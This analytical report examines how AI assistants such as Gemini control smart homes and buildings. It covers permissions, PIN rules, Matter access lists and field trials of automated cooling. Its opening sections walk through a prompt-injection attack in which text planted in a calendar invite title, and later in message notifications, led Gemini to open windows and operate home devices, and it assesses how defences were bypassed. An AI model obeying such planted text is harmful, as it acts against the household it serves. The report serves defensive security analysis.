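Gemini consists of a main model, which plans the steps, and several specialised agents for services such as Calendar, Gmail and Google Home. Google had already restricted how these agents interacted. The calendar agent could not call the home agent, and each agent's working context was private, so the main model received only the agent's output.

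The weakness was in that output. A useful answer to "what's on this week?" has to include meeting titles, and an outsider had written one of them. The title therefore reached the main model, which did have permission to call the home agent. Gemini could not reliably stop untrusted text in its context from directing the home tools.

This is the same problem as in Hardy's compiler. The command to Google Home came from the right account, in a conversation the owner had started, so authentication had worked. The owner had also allowed Gemini to control the windows. But no check established whether this command originated with the owner or the outsider.

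The delay between reading and acting makes a check harder to design. Gemini read the calendar in one turn and called the home tool in a later one, when the user's latest message contained only thanks. A check that examined only that message would have found nothing suspicious. It would need to keep a record of where text came from for the whole conversation, and longer if the assistant saves any of the text to memory.

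Other products can create the same conditions. A household that connects a chat app to both its email and Home Assistant also puts text written by strangers in the same context as tools that control the home.

### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber risks to cars. They calculate likelihood as the mean of six scores between 0 and 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. For the home scenarios, they scored the attack once against Gemini as they found it and again assuming Google had adopted a set of defences.

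| Factor | As found | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an expert with doctoral-level AI skills) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 (an email address) | 0 (how the assistant's defences work) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
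| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| Mean | 15/6 = 2.5 | 7/6 = 1.17 |

A mean of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", so the original attack falls in the top band. Impact is the highest of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. A grid combines impact with likelihood to give the overall risk.

The researchers rated the overall risk of opening the windows as critical because of the privacy impact, since someone outside could photograph people in their home. They rated the safety impact one step lower, at severe, because a burglar could climb in. On safety alone, the overall risk would have been very high. They gave the boiler and the lights a moderate safety rating, which produces a high risk when the attack is very likely. That rating seems reasonable for a boiler with a working thermostat but too low if the thermostat is faulty.

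All three home scenarios also received a minor operational rating because the user could easily reverse the command. Reversing the command would not undo a burglary committed through the open window.

The study's main result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. The published percentage matches 11 of 15, the total when the calendar and email versions of the video-streaming attack are counted separately. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.

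A bigger problem is the word "likelihood", because the six scores measure how easy an attack is. They leave out how many people want to open a stranger's windows, how many homes have motorised windows, and how often an attempt succeeds. The study gives no success rate. Under this method, an easy attack would be rated very likely even if nobody had ever tried it.

The lower score is even weaker evidence, because Nassi and colleagues judged what an attacker would need to get past the defences rather than building the defences and attacking them. The score is also only just below 1.2, the limit for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise it to 8/6, or 1.33, which is "moderately likely", and the rating for the windows would rise from medium to high. An attacker who could prepare in three weeks instead of several months would be enough to add that point.

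The researchers also give all five classes of attack the same six lower scores. They assign five defences to the home scenarios but only one to the misuse of calendar tools, and it is hard to believe that one defence would make an attack harder by exactly the same amount as five.

### Which defences would have protected the home

Nassi and colleagues recommend that agents isolate their contexts from one another and share only their output with the main model. By their own account, Gemini already worked this way, and the planted text reached the main model through an agent's output. To help against this attack, isolation would also have to limit the output, for example by giving the main model the times of meetings but not their titles. That would make the assistant less useful, because people usually want to know what a meeting is about.

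*Blocking chains of tools.* This proposal would prevent agents from launching other agents and require the user's approval for each tool after the first in a single round of processing. But Gemini read the calendar in one round and called the home tool in the next. A limit that reset with each message might have allowed both, so it would have to apply across the whole conversation.

The study proposes barring the assistant from launching other agents once it has used a tool that brings in external data or, in a milder version, requiring the user to confirm the action. This comes closest to repairing the permission failure, because it separates the untrusted text from the authority to act without requiring anyone to recognise an attack. It resembles the rule on privileges that David C cites. However, an owner who asks about the day's meetings and then wants the heating on would have to confirm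 the command or start a new conversation.

The assistant could process a request once with the outside data and once without it, and ask for confirmation if the results differ. In the demonstration, only the run containing the invitation would have operated the windows. But some legitimate requests depend on outside data. If a user says "warm the house an hour before my first meeting", the results should differ, and the user would have to confirm needlessly. This method also roughly doubles the assistant's work.

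Fixed rules could check text for known patterns, such as offensive words or signs of an attempt to call an agent. Such rules take little computation, and a clever argument cannot change their result. But they are narrow, and the researchers stress that an attacker can reword a prompt in many ways.

The study does not count several other measures in the lower score. One is a countdown with a cancel button before the assistant acts, which the researchers recommend only as a last resort because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. It would not protect someone who was asleep or had put the phone down. The researchers also want assistants to report completed actions and offer an undo button, which suits lights better than windows.

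Users can also switch off agents they do not need. Nassi and colleagues encourage this but exclude it from their calculation, arguing that most users are not security experts and that good security should make a function safe instead of removing it. That is a sensible goal for a manufacturer, but for an owner who rarely opens the windows by voice, disconnecting the windows from the assistant is the most dependable defence on the list, because it works however an attacker words the text.

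### Google's response

In June 2025, before the study became public, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) set out five layers of protection:

- classifiers, which are models trained to detect and filter out malicious instructions
- reminders to Gemini, placed around outside content, to keep to the user's task
- the removal of suspicious links and external images
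- user confirmation for certain risky actions
- notices telling users when a defence has stopped something

The post thanks all three researchers by name. Nassi and colleagues say these measures were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests.

Google also sent a formal reply, which the study prints in full. In it, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a live product. Google did not dispute the findings, and said it had sped up work on fixes and deployed them before the study came out. The changes included better classifiers, stricter handling of links, and explicit approval for risky operations involving a user's Google Workspace data, several apps at once, or the control of devices. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) also reported the new confirmation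 requirement for controlling devices.

That requirement is the most relevant change for a home because it applies even when a classifier misses the planted text. How much it helps depends on whether people read what they approve. Google reran the original attacks and many variations against its fixes and reported that the defences held, but it gave no figures.

Andy Wen, a security product director at Google, said in August 2025 that prompt injection would "be with us for a while", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. Two months later, Google opened a reward programme for reports of flaws in its AI products. Its examples of qualifying flaws include planted text that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, though the example does not mean that anyone has done this.

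Writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. By April 2026, Google was using a central policy engine to set rules for confirmations, links and chains of tools. The engine is a policy guard whose rules Google can change faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish does not list the rules, so it is unclear whether they block home commands after Gemini has read an invitation or only require confirmation.

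Google's engineers also measure each defence by simulating attacks with and without it. Nassi and colleagues' lower scores are not based on such measurements. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but does not say how often. The apps named as examples in these tests are Gmail and Docs, not Google Home.

### Reaching the home a second time

SafeBreach told Google in August 2025 that it had found another way to control home devices through Gemini, this time by planting text in message notifications. Google patched the flaw in mid-November, and SafeBreach published the details in June 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. Yair, who co-wrote the calendar study with two others, did the research. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence anybody had used the technique in a real attack.

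The second finding suggests that the study's estimate for a defended assistant was optimistic. Nassi and colleagues had assumed that an attacker would need several months, a cluster of processors and detailed knowledge of the defences, but Yair reported a way around Google's fixes within about two months of Google's formal reply. The comparison is imperfect because Yair already knew the product well and Google may not have adopted the exact defences that the study scored.

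The patch improved the classifiers. If Google changed nothing else, messages from outsiders could still end up in the same context as the tools that control the home, and safety would still depend on recognising the next attack. SecurityWeek does not explain why the confirmation requirement for device control failed to stop this attack, although that is the most important detail for anyone designing permissions.

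Both findings concern Gemini on phones, so they are only indirect evidence about Gemini for Home, Google's version for household speakers and displays. A useful test of that product would show which messages, invitations and web pages it reads, and whether it can still operate devices without approval after reading them.

### How often this happens

The demonstrations show that such an attack was possible on a widely available assistant, but not how many homes were exposed or whether any criminal has tried it. In August 2025, Wen described real-world prompt injection as "exceedingly rare". Google has an interest in reassuring its customers and SafeBreach in worrying them, but no victim is known in either case, which is consistent with Wen's description.

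The available counts of planted instructions come from public web pages. In April 2026 Google reported searching for them in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. Most were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or text meant to keep AI systems away. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete files, mostly with crude methods. This malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but remained small, and Google did not say how many pages it contained.

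Google expects such attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work. Researchers outside the company can also study web pages, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did the same month. But they cannot search other people's calendars and messages, so only Google or another company that runs such services could count the attacks most relevant to homes.

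## What home platforms let an assistant do

The rules for how a home assistant should handle a lock are public. Google, Amazon and Apple all require more than an ordinary request before an assistant unlocks a door, while Home Assistant lets the owner decide whether to require more. Google's rules are much weaker for heating and ovens, although a mistake with either could hurt someone.

The Alexa and Siri entries below describe the rules as of 2025. Amazon was still introducing Alexa+, its version of Alexa built on language models, and may have since set different rules for it.

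| Assistant | Devices it can reach | Actions with extra limits | Residents and guests | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on a phone | All supported devices in the account's homes, including later additions | Cannot unlock doors or complete security actions that need a PIN | Same homes and devices as the signed-in account | Works only while the user lets Google save activity |
| Gemini for Home, on speakers and displays | Compatible devices in the home | Google requires device makers to ask for a PIN for unlocking and some other actions | Anyone in the home can use it | Commands and questions, in Home History |
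| Alexa (2025) | Devices linked to the owner's account | Unlocks by voice only if the owner turns this on and sets a PIN | Anyone near a speaker can give ordinary commands | Voice history |
| Siri with Apple Home (2025) | Accessories in the Home app | On an iPhone, unlocks a door only after the user unlocks the phone | Owner can give guests certain locks, garage doors and alarms at set times | Activity of locks, garage doors and alarms |
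| Home Assistant | Devices the owner exposes | None unless the owner adds them | Same list for everyone who uses the assistant | Device history, kept on the hub |

### Gemini's limits since 2024

Google first connected Gemini to home devices in 2024, through an extension to its phone app. The extension could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, and gave users a link to the Google Home app instead. It also could not start routines (saved sequences of actions), according to T3's *Google upgrades Gemini app with more natural smart home controls*. Google described home control as a convenience not meant for safety-critical or security-critical purposes.

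In April 2026, Google still told users not to rely on Gemini for anything that could injure someone if it failed to start or stop. The rule on security devices now has only one example, unlocking a door, and Google adds that Gemini cannot complete security actions that need a PIN. It is unclear from this whether Google has relaxed the limits on gates and cameras or just shortened the list.

Gemini can now start routines, skipping any step it does not support. This stops a routine from becoming an easy way around the rule on locks. But if a bedtime routine turned off the lights and skipped locking the door, the household might not notice until morning.

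The permission covers every home and device that the user's account can access, including those added later. Somebody who connects Gemini to control their lamps also gives it access to a heater they add next winter. Google lets users disconnect the whole service at any time, but its instructions for the phone app do not describe a way to connect the lamps without the heater, which falls far short of least privilege. 9to5Google reported that Gemini can also control "non-sensitive" devices, such as lights, while the phone is locked.

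Google lists curtains, blinds and shutters as supported devices, so it treats them as a matter of comfort. The shutters in the 2025 calendar demonstration would belong to this group, although the researchers rated opening the windows as a critical risk.

Gemini can now control more appliances through speakers and displays. Google excluded ovens when it let automations start washers, dryers and coffee machines in January 2026. By the end of March, users could ask Gemini for Home to preheat an oven, according to the Google Home release notes (Google, 2026). Preheating an empty oven is usually harmless, but some people store pans and plastic trays in theirs. A model has no information about what is inside unless a person or a camera provides it.

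Google has been more careful with alarms. The January update let automations arm a security system but not disarm it. This is sensible because a missing alarm may let a burglar in, which is worse than the annoyance of an unwanted one.

The May update let automations start when a camera detects an event that the user has described in words, such as a delivery or children walking up to the door. A passer-by can now trigger an automation without an account, a password or a voice command. The danger depends on what the automation does. Turning on a porch light is fine, but opening the garage for anyone carrying a parcel would be a mistake.

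*From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Google Home gained keyless entry in November 2026. Keyless entry for people does not necessarily let Gemini open the door, so this alone does not show that Google has lifted the limit on unlocking.

### Residents, children and guests

Google Home has two main roles, Admin and Member. An Admin can add or remove people and devices. A Member gets basic controls, and an Admin can also give them the Settings permission, which covers full device control and automations, and the Activity permission, which covers the home's history. Google turns both permissions off by default for children under 13.

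Those children can still unlock doors, according to Android Authority. A ten-year-old with an account may therefore open a door that Gemini on a parent's phone cannot. This is defensible because a child usually knows who is asking and is hard to mislead with the title of a calendar event.

The roles matter less when someone talks to a speaker. Once a household switches to Gemini for Home, everyone in the home can use it immediately, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Household managers can limit camera history searches to people whose voices the system recognises, but the guide does not describe a similar restriction for heaters or ovens.

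Google warns that a device may mistake a recording, or another person's voice, for the owner's, so voice recognition is an imperfect check. That risk is tolerable when someone asks the assistant to change a shopping list, but not when they ask it to unlock the front door.

Google can store requests from unrecognised voices in the device owner's account, so a guest's commands may appear in the owner's history. Guest Mode deletes this activity automatically, and anyone in the home can turn it on or off by voice. Guest Mode protects visitors' privacy, but the owner may have no record of a request that caused an accident.

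Google Home also keeps device and home history for up to 60 days, and thermostat history for up to two years. These records could show when the heating came on. To recognise an attack like the one in the calendar study, an investigator would also need the text Gemini read before it sent the command. Google says Home History covers commands and questions, and does not mention such text.

### PINs protect actions

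Google has a separate set of rules for companies that make devices for its platform. Under Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a manufacturer can require either a yes-or-no confirmation or a PIN before carrying out a voice command. To get a product certified, it must require a PIN for:

- unlocking a lock
- opening or closing a door, garage, gate or window
- disarming a security system
- turning a camera on or off
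- restarting or updating a router, or changing its network settings

Locking a door needs no PIN, so the rule depends on the action as well as the device. This matches the danger better than a rule based on the device alone. Google does not recommend a plain yes-or-no confirmation for security devices, because anyone can say yes.

Google also requires a yes-or-no confirmation for changing the temperature of an air conditioner in Japan. The rule does not mention other countries or ordinary heaters, so this safeguard against unwanted heating covers only a small share of homes.

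The manufacturer's software checks the PIN and refuses a language model's command to open the door if the PIN is wrong. This simple policy guard works against both honest errors and planted instructions, provided the model does not have the PIN. The protection would be weaker if the PIN had come up earlier in a conversation or the model could find it in the owner's notes.

A manufacturer may also make the check depend on the situation. In Google's example, a door requires a PIN only when the owner's key fob is not nearby. Researchers have since compared rules of this kind, which depend on the state of the home, with checks by a model.

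These rules refer to Google Assistant, the older product that Gemini is replacing, so they do not establish that Gemini can ask for a PIN. Other evidence suggests that it often could not. In a Google support forum thread, *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a Google representative advised a customer to switch their watch back to Google Assistant, which still supported security-related actions. The customer switched both their watch and their phone. Another customer, who rides a motorcycle, asked Google to add PIN support because opening things by voice was more convenient.

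A household that has moved its speakers to Gemini for Home cannot use this workaround, because Google does not let it switch back. The restriction on unlocking improves security if it stops a misled model from opening the door. But it also removes a useful function from people who have trouble using a phone or a key, some of whom probably bought a smart lock for that reason.

Residents can still use the Google Home app. According to Google, some locks need a passcode for remote unlocking, and users can save it on a particular phone so that they can unlock with one tap. An Admin can also create a guest code, which always works unless the Admin limits it to certain dates. A cleaner's code can therefore expire automatically, but Gemini's connection to the home lasts until somebody removes it.

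### Exposed devices and access tokens

In Home Assistant, the owner exposes individual entities to the assistant rather than whole devices. An entity is a single item that the assistant can control or read, and one device can have several. A smart lock may have one entity for the bolt and another for the battery. If the owner exposes only the battery entity, the assistant can warn that the battery is low but cannot check or move the bolt.

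This control is finer than choosing by device but coarser than choosing by action. If the owner exposes the bolt, the assistant can both lock and unlock it. To allow only locking, the owner has to build that function. Home Assistant lets users write their own intents, which are named requests linked to a fixed script. An owner could write one that locks the front door, make it available to the model, and leave the bolt unexposed. The model could then lock the door but not unlock it. This takes some skill, and most owners will probably just expose the bolt.

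Home Assistant's built-in intents exclude administrative work, such as creating automations or managing devices. The platform also gives an agent access to only one set of tools at a time, mainly because models make more mistakes when they have many tools. This limit improves security too, though owners may care more about reliability.

Excluding administrative tasks limits how much an assistant can help when something breaks. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) describes an agent meant to help recover failed automations and respond to devices going offline. The researchers, at Oregon State University, found Home Assistant's usual interface for models too limited, so they connected the agent to the program's general web interface with an access token that gave it a privileged user's access.

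They took several precautions. The token was temporary, and its owner could revoke it immediately. They wrote the agent's tools by hand and did not give it access to the part of the system that controls the operating system and network. When they asked it to reach those areas anyway, it tried with the tools it had and failed. They also left critical devices out of the test home, which contained dummy devices and a few real ones, such as a smart light.

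When an owner exposes entities to an assistant, the hub restricts what the model can reach. In the Oregon State set-up, by contrast, the hub received a privileged user's token, and much of the restriction came from the tools the researchers had written. An owner who used the same kind of token but gave the agent a more general tool, such as one that could send any web request, would lose much of that protection without changing any Home Assistant settings. A short expiry date on the token would shorten the period of risk without reducing what the agent could do during it.

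The benefit of the wider access is also unclear. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate 50 tests of failure recovery and checked each one by hand. The tests covered power failures, conflicting sensor readings, threats to life and other problems, and the researchers used 25 of them for the final evaluation. They scored the agents with F1, a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary commands. The best average was 48.6%, give or take 10 points. The same models did much better on ordinary requests involving several devices, where the best score was 89.9%. Models available in December 2026 are more capable than the ones tested, which included GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the scores should be higher now, but the agents tested did worst on the tasks that required the most authority.

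A more cautious owner could let the agent only read logs and propose a repair, then make the change themselves. This keeps most of the benefit, since finding the fault often takes the most time.

### What Matter's access lists can express

Matter is a standard that lets a device work with hubs from Amazon, Apple, Google, Samsung and others. Each Matter device stores an access control list and refuses any command that the list does not allow. The device does this check itself, so the protection still applies if another program on the home network sends commands it shouldn't.

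Each entry in the list grants a level of privilege to a controller, such as a hub, or to a group of controllers. The main levels are view, operate, manage and administer. An entry can also limit access to certain parts of the device, so that a controller could use the light on a ceiling fan but not the fan.

For a lock, "operate" covers both locking and unlocking. The list has no entry for "lock only", "unlock only when somebody is home" or "heat to at most 22 degrees". A lock can also require a PIN for remote commands, which helps, but that setting is not part of the list.

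The access list also causes a problem for agents because it identifies the hub that sent a command, not what triggered it. The lock can verify that the hub is approved, but not whether the owner tapped a button or a language model on the hub made a tool call. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the hub in place of the compiler. A manufacturer could partly solve it by giving the agent its own controller identity, with "view" access to the lock and "operate" access to the lights. The lock would then reject the agent's command even if the hub's other software failed to stop it.

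Granting permission for a whole device is too coarse because the potential harm depends on which function is used. Turning an oven off is nearly always safe, but turning it on may not be. People seem to recognize this without security training. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things* (2018), Weijia He and colleagues surveyed 425 people and found that the rules they wanted for a single device differed greatly between functions and also depended on who was using it. The researchers recommended setting permissions by function instead of by device.

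Setting permissions for each action is better than setting them for each device, but it can still be wrong when safety depends on conditions. A valve, for example, may be safe to open only when the tank is empty. Finer rules also take more work to write and understand. A household with 21 devices and five actions for each would have to make 105 decisions before considering who is asking or when. Most people will not do that, so the manufacturer's defaults matter more than the range of options.

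### Smart-home apps had the same problem

*Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), by Earlence Fernandes, Jaeyeon Jung and Atul Prakash, examined 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. More than 55% had access to commands they did not use, because the platform grouped commands too broadly. For example, an app that only needed to lock a door at night also received permission to unlock it.

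SmartThings also gave apps access to whole devices. An app that asked only to read a lock's battery level could also receive the lock's other functions. More than 40% of the apps gained functions this way that they neither requested nor used. The researchers showed that weaknesses in the platform could let an app steal door codes, plant new ones, turn off a home's vacation mode or cause a false fire alarm.

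Several of these faults recur with assistants. Matter's "operate" level and Home Assistant's exposure setting both grant locking and unlocking together. Gemini's permission on the phone is broader than any the SmartThings apps requested, since it covers devices the owner has not bought yet. But Home Assistant's separate entities fix the battery problem, and Google's PIN rule separates locking from unlocking.

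The 55% figure has no direct equivalent for agents. Fernandes and colleagues could read an app's code, list the commands it might send, and compare them with its permissions, but an agent has no fixed list of commands. It may go a year without using the garage door and then open it because somebody phrased a request differently. An owner therefore cannot safely set an agent's permissions from its past behaviour alone, and has to decide which actions it should never take.

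### When the product differs from its documentation

Published rules are better evidence of what a company intends than of what its product does, partly because companies update products faster than help pages. For example, the lock maker Nuki tells customers that Google Home no longer supports locking or unlocking by voice, because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation on actions that need a PIN. Directly below this, it still lists "lock the front door" as a supported command.

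Google's release notes record cases in which the assistant did not behave as users expected. In March 2026, Google changed Gemini so that "turn off all lights" affects only the current home when an account has several. The same update limited "turn off the kitchen" to the lights. Both changes narrowed what a command could do without any user changing a permission. Google says it produces the notes with Gemini's help and that they may need corrections.

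In May Google reduced how often Gemini wrongly claimed that it could not do something it supported. When Gemini refuses to unlock a door, the cause may be a firm rule or an error, and the next attempt may have a different result. 9to5Google reported that Google called Gemini for Home "non-deterministic" when it introduced the early version.

A tester could settle some of this by repeating the same forbidden request many times, in different words and from different accounts, and checking whether the bolt ever moved. This test would be most informative for a limit that depends on the model's judgement. If the lock itself requires a PIN, an owner could learn nearly as much from a few attempts and a look at the lock's settings.

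## Field trials of automated control in buildings

Researchers have let software run the cooling of large buildings for months at a time and measured the results. Most of this software used machine learning trained on sensor readings, not a language model. It takes in numbers and puts out settings, so its input contains no text in which an outsider could plant instructions. These trials are still the best precedent for AI agents, because an owner has to decide on the same limits, checks and overrides whatever kind of program chooses the settings.

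### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its sister company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who checked each one and entered it themselves. The operators found this too much work and asked whether they could get the energy savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later system that controlled the equipment directly.

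Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use. The program discarded any combination that it rated as low-confidence or that broke the operators' safety limits. It sent the best remaining combination to the data centre, where the local controller checked the settings against its own limits before applying them.

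The local check still works if the cloud program fails, but it cannot catch a setting that is within the limits but wrong for that day.

The system also monitored itself for breaches of the limits, stayed in constant contact with the data centre, and switched to a neutral state if a breach occurred. Operators could override it or leave AI control at any time, and the plant's conventional rules then took over. The engineers made these transfers gradual to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. An owner who removes the old controls when installing an agent would lose this fallback to conventional rules.

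At launch, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the data centres had used in the past, and after nine months the improvement was about 30%. Gamble and Gao had kept it within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for more safety. They compared the plants' performance with past performance, so better maintenance or milder weather could explain part of the gain. They do not report how often the local controller rejected a setting or operators took over. Those rates would be more useful for designing permissions than the energy figure.

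### Two commercial cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a more careful test. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, used similar software to run chillers, which cool water for air conditioning, at two plants. One served a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

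At each site, the software and Trane's ordinary controller ran on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The software saved 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These figures are much smaller than Google's but better supported. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger at a neglected plant.

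The software could change 12 settings, including which equipment was on. It had to stay within 59 limits on those settings and 24 on later sensor readings, such as water temperatures. The limits on settings are easy to enforce, because the program can discard any setting outside the permitted range. Enforcing the limits on sensor readings requires predicting those readings, and the predictions may be wrong.

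To estimate how wrong, the researchers trained several neural networks on the same data, each with a different random start, and measured how much their predictions differed. The software kept a setting only if:

average prediction + α × standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

α determines how cautious the software is. Suppose the limit is 8°C and α is 1. If the networks predict 7.5°C on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total is 7.8 and the setting passes. If they predict 7.4°C with a standard deviation of 0.8, the total is 8.2 and the software discards the setting, even though its average is lower. This rule offers little protection when all the networks make the same mistake, which is possible because they were trained on the same data. In practice, the software stayed within the sensor limits about as often as Trane's controller did. The building management system also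 ran its own safety checks and could alter a setting before passing it to the equipment.

The software occasionally experimented by favouring a setting within the limits whose effect on energy use was uncertain, so that it could learn from the result. Experiments like this are part of how such a system improves. But an owner who has agreed to automatic cooling has not necessarily agreed to experiments on a building with a clinic in it, so permission to experiment should probably be a separate decision.

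The limits were hard to write because facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of limits left the software with no permitted setting, and others were so tight that Trane's own controller broke them. Anyone writing a policy guard for an agent is likely to have the same trouble.

### A language model in a Yokohama office

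*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes an early 2024 test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama, Japan. The office had seven air-conditioning units and about 19 people at work on an average day. Every two hours, the model received sensor readings, earlier results and the workers' comfort ratings. It then proposed a target temperature for each unit or proposed turning the unit off. The researchers ran each request ten times and used the most common answer.

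The paper describes an AI that can "autonomously determine" temperature settings, but the model could not write to any equipment. Human operators checked its settings for safety, and people entered them by hand. The researchers also put a permitted range, such as 18 to 26°C, in the model's prompt. A model can ignore such a limit, so safety depended on the operators' checks.

The office used 48% less electricity than under its normal settings, and the workers' discomfort score fell by 26%. The energy figure is weak evidence of how much the AI itself saves. The trial covered 38 calendar days, split between three ways of running the system, and the best result comes from only 13 days. The comparison was with units fixed at 23°C in an automatic mode. In the published examples, the model often set units to around 20°C or turned them off, which a building manager could have tried without AI.

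A version that also received a map of where people were sitting saved less (35%). Without the map, the model could turn off the heating in an occupied area because nobody there had submitted a rating. Some of the extra saving without the map may therefore have come from not heating areas where people were cold but hadn't complained.

GPT-4 was also erratic. In a preliminary exercise with four imaginary rooms and a target of 22°C, it requested more cooling for a room at 19°C than for one at 23°C. Current models are much better, but when the researchers later gave the office data to newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0, some proposed temperatures that varied by around 2°C between runs. That much variation is tolerable in an office, so offices are a sensible place to start.

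### Mostly simulations

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published up to March 2026. Four reported pilots in real buildings, and none reported sustained use. Of the 15 studies about control, 12 used only simulations, one used past records from a real building, and two described the Yokohama trial. That trial is therefore the only one in the reviewed studies where a language model's choices affected the temperature in an occupied building, and people carried out those choices.

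A study described as a field trial may not have controlled a real building. One study of a hospital's chillers was presented as a field study, but Neubauer and colleagues found that its methods section described a simulator calibrated to the plant. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) used real energy data from buildings but only simulated the changes to devices. Such studies can test whether a model picks a reasonable setting, but not whether the setting reaches the right machine or whether occupants object.

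Another pilot let people ask questions about a building's sensor data in ordinary language. The model could not take in enough text at once for routine use, a limit that newer models have largely removed. Permission to read sensor data is much safer to grant first than permission to change settings, although the model's answers can still mislead an operator.

Neubauer and colleagues concluded in their review that no use of language models was ready for routine adoption. A single reviewer classified the studies. The search left out preprints and commercial products, so companies may have gone further than the review shows, but outsiders cannot judge how well those products work without published results.

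Conventional analytics software already has more write access. In *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*, Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues describe 44 buildings in which such software can send corrections to the controls. For a one-off repair, the software identifies the fault and a person authorises the change, while for continuous control it keeps sending new targets without approval each time. In one test, it checked 250 units against the site's temperature policy and found 30 cases outside the permitted range.

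An agent could propose repairs in the same way, but there is little evidence for this arrangement. The researchers present ten successful tests, most lasting only hours or days, and do not report energy savings from them.

### What an occupied building reveals

The most instructive failures occurred in an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reports on software that controlled two of the building's floors for a total of 104 days between 2020 and 2025. The software used a physics-based model of the building and weather forecasts, with no language model, and cut energy use by 40 to 45% in the first two rounds of tests.

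During a wildfire, staff closed the dampers that let in outside air, but the software kept planning as if outside air were available, and it malfunctioned. The researchers then added a wildfire mode that set the available outside air to zero. In 2025 several compressors stopped working, but their control signals stayed at 100%. After the researchers corrected the software's limits, it cooled the building overnight with outside air to prepare for the next warm day.

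A simulation would have included these events only if somebody had thought of them. The cooling trials with Trane produced a similar surprise when temperature sensors drifted and then jumped after recalibration. Field trials also show how much human help a system needs. At Berkeley, staff noticed both problems and changed the software, so the trial offers less reassurance about leaving an agent unattended.

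Long trials are rare. Zanetti and colleagues cite a review of 2,892 studies, only 17 of which covered more than 30 days in a large, occupied commercial building. Trial sites are also unusual because they need suitable controls and a manager willing to take part. According to NIST, 60% of US commercial buildings over about 4,600 square metres have an automation system, compared with 13% of smaller ones.

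The people reporting the results often had a stake in them. Google tested its own system in its own data centres, Trane's employees helped write the study of the commercial plants, and two of the Yokohama study's five authors work for Mitsubishi Electric, which makes air conditioners. The Berkeley researchers tested their own software in their laboratory's building. Ownership doesn't affect electricity meter readings, but owners can choose which sites and failures to describe, and their experts are close by when something breaks.

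The trials are also too short to establish safety. At each of Trane's sites, the software ran the controls for about 45 days and made a decision every five minutes, or roughly 13,000 decisions. Even if none had been dangerous, and assuming the decisions were independent, this would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 4,300, which still allows one dangerous decision every 15 days. In Yokohama, the 13 days provided about 65 rounds of decisions, so even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure every four or five days.

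### Which command wins

During the wildfire, staff and software had conflicting plans for the same dampers. BACnet, a standard protocol for building equipment that many buildings use, settles such conflicts with a fixed rule. Each value that several senders can command has 16 numbered slots, and the equipment follows the filled slot with the lowest number.

Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* lists the standard uses of the 16 priority levels. Level 1 is for manual life-safety commands, level 2 for automatic ones, level 5 for protecting critical equipment, level 6 for minimum on and off times, and level 8 for a human operator. Each site can assign the other levels. A command without a priority goes into level 16. A sender clears a level by writing an empty value to it, and if all 16 are empty, the equipment uses a preset default.

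Suppose an agent adjusts an outside-air damper at level 16, and the building's smoke-control plan requires that damper to close during a fire.

| Event | Level 2 (smoke control) | Level 8 (operator) | Level 16 (agent) | Damper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent requests 40% open | Empty | Empty | 40% | 40% open |
| Smoke control closes the damper | 0% | Empty | 40% | Closed |
| Agent detects stale air and requests 80% | 0% | Empty | 80% | Closed |
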